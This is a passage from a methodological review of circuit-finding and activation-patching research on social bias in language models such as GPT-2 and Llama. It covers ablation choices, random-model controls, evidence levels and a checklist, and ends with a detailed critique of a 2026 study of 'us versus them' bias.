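Miller and colleagues (2024) compared seven earlier studies, including the one by Vig and colleagues, and found that no two had made the same six choices about method. When they retested published circuits, small changes in method often led to significantly different faithfulness scores. They conclude that these scores reflect the researcher's choices as well as the circuit.

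An invented example shows how this could mislead a study of bias. Suppose one MLP block adds 1 to the logit gap in favour of "he" on every prompt, while one head adds −3 after "nurse" and 1 after "doctor". The full gap is then −2 for "nurse" and 2 for "doctor". A researcher proposes that the head alone is the circuit and ablates the block in two ways.

| Replacement for the MLP block | Gap after "nurse" | Gap after "doctor" | Faithfulness |
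|---|---|---|---|
| Its average over all prompts (1) | −2 | 2 | 100% for both |
| Zero | −3 | 1 | 150% and 50% |

Neither ablation is wrong. Ablating with an average preserves whatever is the same on every prompt, so the score of 100% means only that the head explains the difference between occupations. The head doesn't explain the model's general preference for "he", which comes from the block. A paper that reported the 100% without stating the replacement value could lead readers to think the head was responsible for the whole bias.

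The result can also depend on the direction of the test. If a researcher runs the original prompt and replaces all activations outside the circuit with those from another prompt, information about the original can reach the output only through the circuit. Miller and colleagues point out that if the researcher instead runs the other prompt and restores the circuit's activations from the original, the restored information can also travel along connections outside the circuit. A circuit that lacks an important connection might therefore pass the second test and fail the first.

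### Testing a finding against chance

The dead salmon in the title comes from a 2009 study in neuroscience. Researchers put the fish in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people and ran a standard analysis, which found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many regions without correcting for their number, so some matched by luck. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a similar control for neural networks. The researcher applies the whole method to networks that cannot contain the mechanism, such as copies with random weights, and calculates

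p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the real model) / (B + 1),

where B is the number of controls. With 20 controls, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

In one experiment using BERT and 1,000 sentences from film reviews, probes on every layer predicted whether a sentence was positive or negative much better than guessing. But none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random copies. The other layers can still contain the information, because much of it is already in the token vectors and remains after a pass through random layers. Comparing probes only with guessing therefore credits the trained layers with information they didn't add.

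A model with random weights is a less useful control for testing a bias circuit. In the random copy of GPT-2 that Vig and colleagues tested, the total effect was close to zero, so there would be almost no bias for a circuit to reproduce. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists other controls, including shuffled labels, partly trained models and models in which only one block is random.

The most direct way to show that particular heads matter is to compare them with other heads in the same model. The formula still works if B is the number of random sets of heads, each the same size as the selected set. The lowest possible p is 1/(B + 1), so a study needs enough random sets to make a low p possible. With one set, p can't be lower than 0.5. Alam used ten, so even if the selected heads had reduced bias more than all ten, p would have been 1/11, or about 0.09.

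According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the closest existing version of this practice for circuits is *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi et al., 2024). It adds hypothesis tests to criteria such as faithfulness, so a circuit has to pass a statistical test, not just score highly.

These controls protect against false alarms, but they can't show that a method finds the real cause. For that, researchers need a model whose mechanism they already know. The network with parts A and B is one example, and toy models A, B and C are others. A more realistic test would plant a bias in a working language model:

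1. Take a small model and some occupations for which it has almost no pronoun preference.
2. Change the weights of one head so that it raises the logit of "he" after those occupations.
3. Ask someone who doesn't know which head it was to locate the bias.
4. Repeat this with other heads, and count how often the method identifies the right one and how many others it names as well.

A planted bias is probably tidier than one learned from text, so passing this test would be a minimum requirement. Planting a backup as well, as in model C, would make the test harder. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that its method fully recovered the circuit of a toy model. Méloux and colleagues quote that result as an example of papers assuming the circuit is unique, so a good test should also check whether other circuits in the planted model would have passed.

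### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi and colleagues propose that authors sort their claims into three levels, based on the kind of evidence that could support them. The table applies these levels to an attention head in GPT-2 and the prompt about the nurse.

| Evidence | What a researcher does | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associational | Predicts gender from the head's activations | Gender is decodable from this head | The model uses this head to choose the pronoun |
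| Interventional | Replaces the head's activation on many prompts | Changing this head changes the average pronoun gap under the tested conditions | This head is the mechanism, or will matter on other prompts |
| Counterfactual | Establishes what one particular run would have produced with a different activation | On this prompt, the change would have produced "he" | The same change would work on other prompts |

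Evidence at one level does not justify a claim at the next. Joshi and colleagues also want authors to specify the quantity they measured, the interventions they allowed and the explanations that those interventions cannot tell apart. They give the example of two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be distinguished with a magnet. Similarly, toy models A and C cannot be told apart until someone changes what part 1 writes.

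Lin and Liu borrow a convention from economics, where authors who claim a causal effect state the assumptions under which their data would reveal it. They ask interpretability researchers to:

- say in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim
- name the strategy that supports it
- list the assumptions in a numbered section
- test each important assumption, or say what would count against it
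- explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed

Activation patching relies on three assumptions: the components tested cover all the causal paths, the patch does not activate a path that is normally dormant, and the metric captures the behaviour in question. The third is easy to overlook in research on bias. For example, one model got a perfect score by rejecting every applicant.

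Lin and Liu audited ten papers and found that five treated a score such as faithfulness as causal support without separating it from the assumptions behind it. None of the ten had a section on such assumptions. In a second audit, of 30 papers, they again found no such section, and 19 to 26 papers treated a score this way, depending on how the coders' disagreements were settled.

The audits are weak evidence about the field as a whole. One person coded the ten papers. For the 30 papers, two coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not have found a section on assumptions in the main text. Their agreement on whether a paper disclosed assumptions was also low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. But the argument for disclosure doesn't depend on these counts, because a reader can't judge whether a patching result identifies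 a mechanism without knowing what it assumes. Lin and Liu anticipate a more serious objection, which is that authors could paste in a standard list of assumptions, and a list helps only if it leads someone to test them.

### A graded checklist

The checklist below is based on these proposals and on problems in earlier studies of bias. Each claim requires the evidence in its own rows and in all the rows above it.

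| Claim | Evidence required | Error it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| This component affects the metric on these prompts | Isolated contrast: the two prompts differ only in the group feature, and the metric compares the groups | The component responds to something else that changed |
| This component contributes to the bias | Held-out prompts: researchers choose the component on one set and test it on another | The component fits the quirks of one list |
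| | Random components: many sets of equal size, from similar layers | Any disruption of that size would have lowered the metric |
| | Specificity: other abilities and legitimate uses of group information survive | The model looks fair because it no longer works |
| These components account for most of the bias | Necessity and sufficiency: removing them removes most of the bias, and they reproduce most of it on their own | A small contributor passes for the whole cause |
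| | Group tests: researchers patch possible backups together and follow single connections | Self-repair hides a component, or a circuit omits one of two sufficient paths |
| This is the mechanism | Repetition: the result holds in other wordings, with other reasonable ablations and in other models | The account describes a sentence template, a method or one training run |
| | New prediction: the account correctly predicts a result that its rivals do not | Researchers fitted the explanation to results they already had |

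An isolated contrast is needed first because later checks can't make up for a missing one. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model whose training data contains no female doctors and no men in other jobs. A neuron that makes the model write the masculine "el" could respond to doctors or to men, and every test on similar data would fit both explanations. Responding to doctors would mean the model is choosing gender by profession, whereas responding to men may only mean it is expressing a gender stated in the text. Testing the neuron on sentences about female doctors, or about men in other jobs, would show which explanation is right.

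Held-out prompts matter more as the number of candidates grows. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads but more than 32,000 connections between components, and the largest of 32,000 estimated effects will look impressive even if all of them are noise. Measuring the top connections again on prompts that weren't used to select them removes this inflation.

Tests of necessity and sufficiency need to measure the size of an effect as well as its direction. Removing a set of heads might lower the bias by a statistically significant 4%, which would show that the heads contribute to the bias but not that it is located in them. Studies can prevent this confusion by reporting what share of the total effect disappears when the heads are removed and what share the heads reproduce alone.

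A failed replication does not always refute a claim, since a circuit that appears in only one version of GPT-2 may still be the mechanism in that version. Failure after a trivial rewording of the prompt is stronger evidence against the claim, because the same weights process both prompts. Lee and colleagues describe a refusal feature that researchers had found in chat data but that did not carry over to ordinary web text, even in the same model.

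The last item is a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. Suppose a researcher believes that an MLP block in GPT-2 writes "female" at the word "nurse" and that one attention head copies it to the end of the sentence. They could measure what the block writes for 100 untested occupations and predict the pronoun gap for each from that, before running the rest of the model. They could also predict that changing the block's output will not affect the pronoun if the head's activation is held fixed. If the pronoun still changed, the information must have taken another route.

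An attribution that passes every check could still be one of several explanations that fit the evidence. Any remaining alternative would have to predict the same results for every intervention tried so far, which is the most that experiments of this kind can establish.

### Applying the checklist to "us versus them"

In *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) studied whether language models write more positively about "us" than about "them". Their 660 prompts combined 165 identities with four sentence patterns, such as "Consider yourself liberals. We are so". They tested GPT-2 small, GPT-2 large, Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, and used attribution patching to rank the connections, or edges, between components. They conclude that a small set of edges accounts for most of the bias, that this set changes with further training, and that it also supports general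 language ability.

The behaviour appears in longer texts. In 75 pairs of 30-token continuations per model, the "we" versions scored 0.057 to 0.108 higher for sentiment than the "they" versions, and the difference was statistically significant in all four models. This is a total effect and does not depend on how the edges are ranked.

For the ranking, Prama and colleagues used a different metric. They took the most likely next words, added up the probabilities of the positive ones and subtracted those of the negative ones. They did this separately for "we" and "they" prompts, so each score measures how positive the next word tends to be, not the gap between the groups. The "they" score was higher than the "we" score in every model. Unless the researchers reversed the sign for "they" without saying so, the next word tended to be more positive after "they" prompts, which is the opposite of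 the pattern in the longer texts.

The contrast has a related problem, because the source prompt in the main analyses replaced "liberals" with "abc" but kept "we". The highest-ranked edges therefore respond to the identity, not to "we" as opposed to "they". Prama and colleagues also tried swapping the pronouns, which is the contrast their question requires, but preferred "abc" because small circuits usually came closer to the full model's score with it.

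#### How much do 30 edges reproduce?

To test whether the 30 highest-ranked edges were sufficient, they ablated all the others and reported the absolute difference between this circuit's score and the full model's. The shares below are calculated from that difference, assuming the circuit scored lower than the full model.

| Model | "We" score | Difference | Share reproduced | "They" score | Difference | Share reproduced |
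|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.277 | 0.168 | 39% | 0.293 | 0.203 | 31% |
| GPT-2 large | 0.250 | 0.214 | 14% | 0.289 | 0.220 | 24% |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.175 | 0.142 | 19% | 0.246 | 0.209 | 15% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.233 | 0.150 | 36% | 0.267 | 0.190 | 29% |

An absolute difference doesn't show whether the circuits scored above or below the full model, but either way they missed its score by 61% to 86% of its value. Prama and colleagues describe this as recovering a substantial portion of the signal, but a circuit that reproduces 14% to 39% of a metric is not sufficient for it.

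They also plot how the attribution score, which estimates the edges' importance, falls as they remove more of the top-ranked edges. In GPT-2 small and Llama-3, removing 5% of the edges lowers this score by at least 90%. When they patched the top 5% of edges in GPT-2 small and measured the model's output, the bias metric fell by 5.66%. The curves therefore show that a few edges hold most of the estimated importance, but not that the model's behaviour depends on them to the same degree.

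#### Ranked edges and random edges

The best evidence in the study comes from patching the top 1% of each model's edges and comparing the result with that of patching the same number of randomly chosen, highly active edges. The table also gives the increase in perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Edges patched | Fall in metric, ranked | Fall in metric, random | Rise in perplexity, ranked | Rise in perplexity, random |
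|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 325 | 3.24% | 1.62% | 440 | 1,576,099 |
| GPT-2 large | 8,107 | 14.76% | 5.69% | 2,020 | 1,536,265 |
| Llama-2 7B | 5,423 | 26.41% | 6.27% | 6,256 | 8,023 |
| Llama-3 8B | 5,423 | 35.60% | 9.88% | 101,349 | 303,301 |

The ranked edges lowered the metric two to four times as much as the random ones in all four models, so the ranking picks out edges that matter more for this metric than most active edges do. Prama and colleagues give a single figure for each random comparison, without a range. Alam's random sets of heads varied widely, so the 1.62-point difference in GPT-2 small could easily be chance. The larger differences in the Llama models are more convincing. Prama and colleagues report no held-out prompts, however, so part of the ranked edges' advantage may come from testing them on the same prompts used to select them.

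Patching ten times as many edges hardly changed the result in the Llama models. In Llama-3, the metric fell by 35.43% with the top 10% of edges, almost the same as with the top 1%. One explanation is that these edges carry nearly everything that changes when "liberals" becomes "abc", and that the rest of the metric doesn't depend on the identity. Checking this would require measuring the metric on the "abc" prompts themselves, which would give the total effect. Without that measurement, a fall of 35% could be a third of the total effect or all of it.

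Patching also raised perplexity, so part of the fall in the metric could come from a model that no longer predicts sensible words rather than from a specific effect on bias. Patching random edges in GPT-2 small raised perplexity by more than 1.5 million, whereas guessing uniformly among its 50,257 tokens would give a perplexity of 50,257. In Llama-3, patching even the ranked edges raised it by about 101,000, close to the 128,256 that uniform guessing would give. But patching random edges did more damage by this measure and lowered the metric less than patching ranked edges, so damage alone probably doesn't explain the difference between them.

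Prama and colleagues take the losses as a sign that the bias shares pathways with general language processing. But patching random edges raised perplexity more than patching the ranked ones in every comparison, and on two other language tests the losses were often similar. If the ranked edges were unusually important for language, patching them should have done more harm than patching random ones. The results are better evidence that replacing hundreds or thousands of activations at once breaks a model, whichever edges a researcher chooses.

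#### Edges that change with training

Prama and colleagues also compared the top 300 edges before and after further training. Training on Shakespeare left 92% of the "we" edges in place in GPT-2 small but only 2% in Llama-2. Training to reduce the bias left 98% in place in GPT-2 small and none in Llama-3. But when they ranked Llama-3's edges on "we" and "they" prompts together, 84% stayed the same.

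They calculated that two random sets of 300 edges would overlap by less than 1%, so most of the overlaps are not due to chance. But the instability needs the same baseline as the study by Chandna and colleagues, which is the overlap between two halves of the prompts in an unchanged model. If a mechanism had really moved in Llama-3, it would be hard to explain an overlap of 84% on a set that includes the same "we" prompts, whereas an unstable ranking could produce both numbers.

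In GPT-2 small, nearly the same edges ranked highest before and after the debiasing training. If the training made the model less biased, a high rank doesn't indicate how biased the model is. Prama and colleagues don't report the metric after this training, which would show whether it worked.

At most, the study supports the claim that, on these prompts, replacing the activations of the top-ranked edges with those from an "abc" prompt makes the likely next words less positive, and does so more than replacing those of equally many random active edges. This holds most clearly in the two Llama models. This effect concerns how a named identity affects positive wording. To connect it with the gap in the longer texts, researchers would have to rank the edges again with prompts that differ only in "we" and "they", use a metric that subtracts one group's score from the other's, and test the chosen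 edges on identities not used in the ranking.
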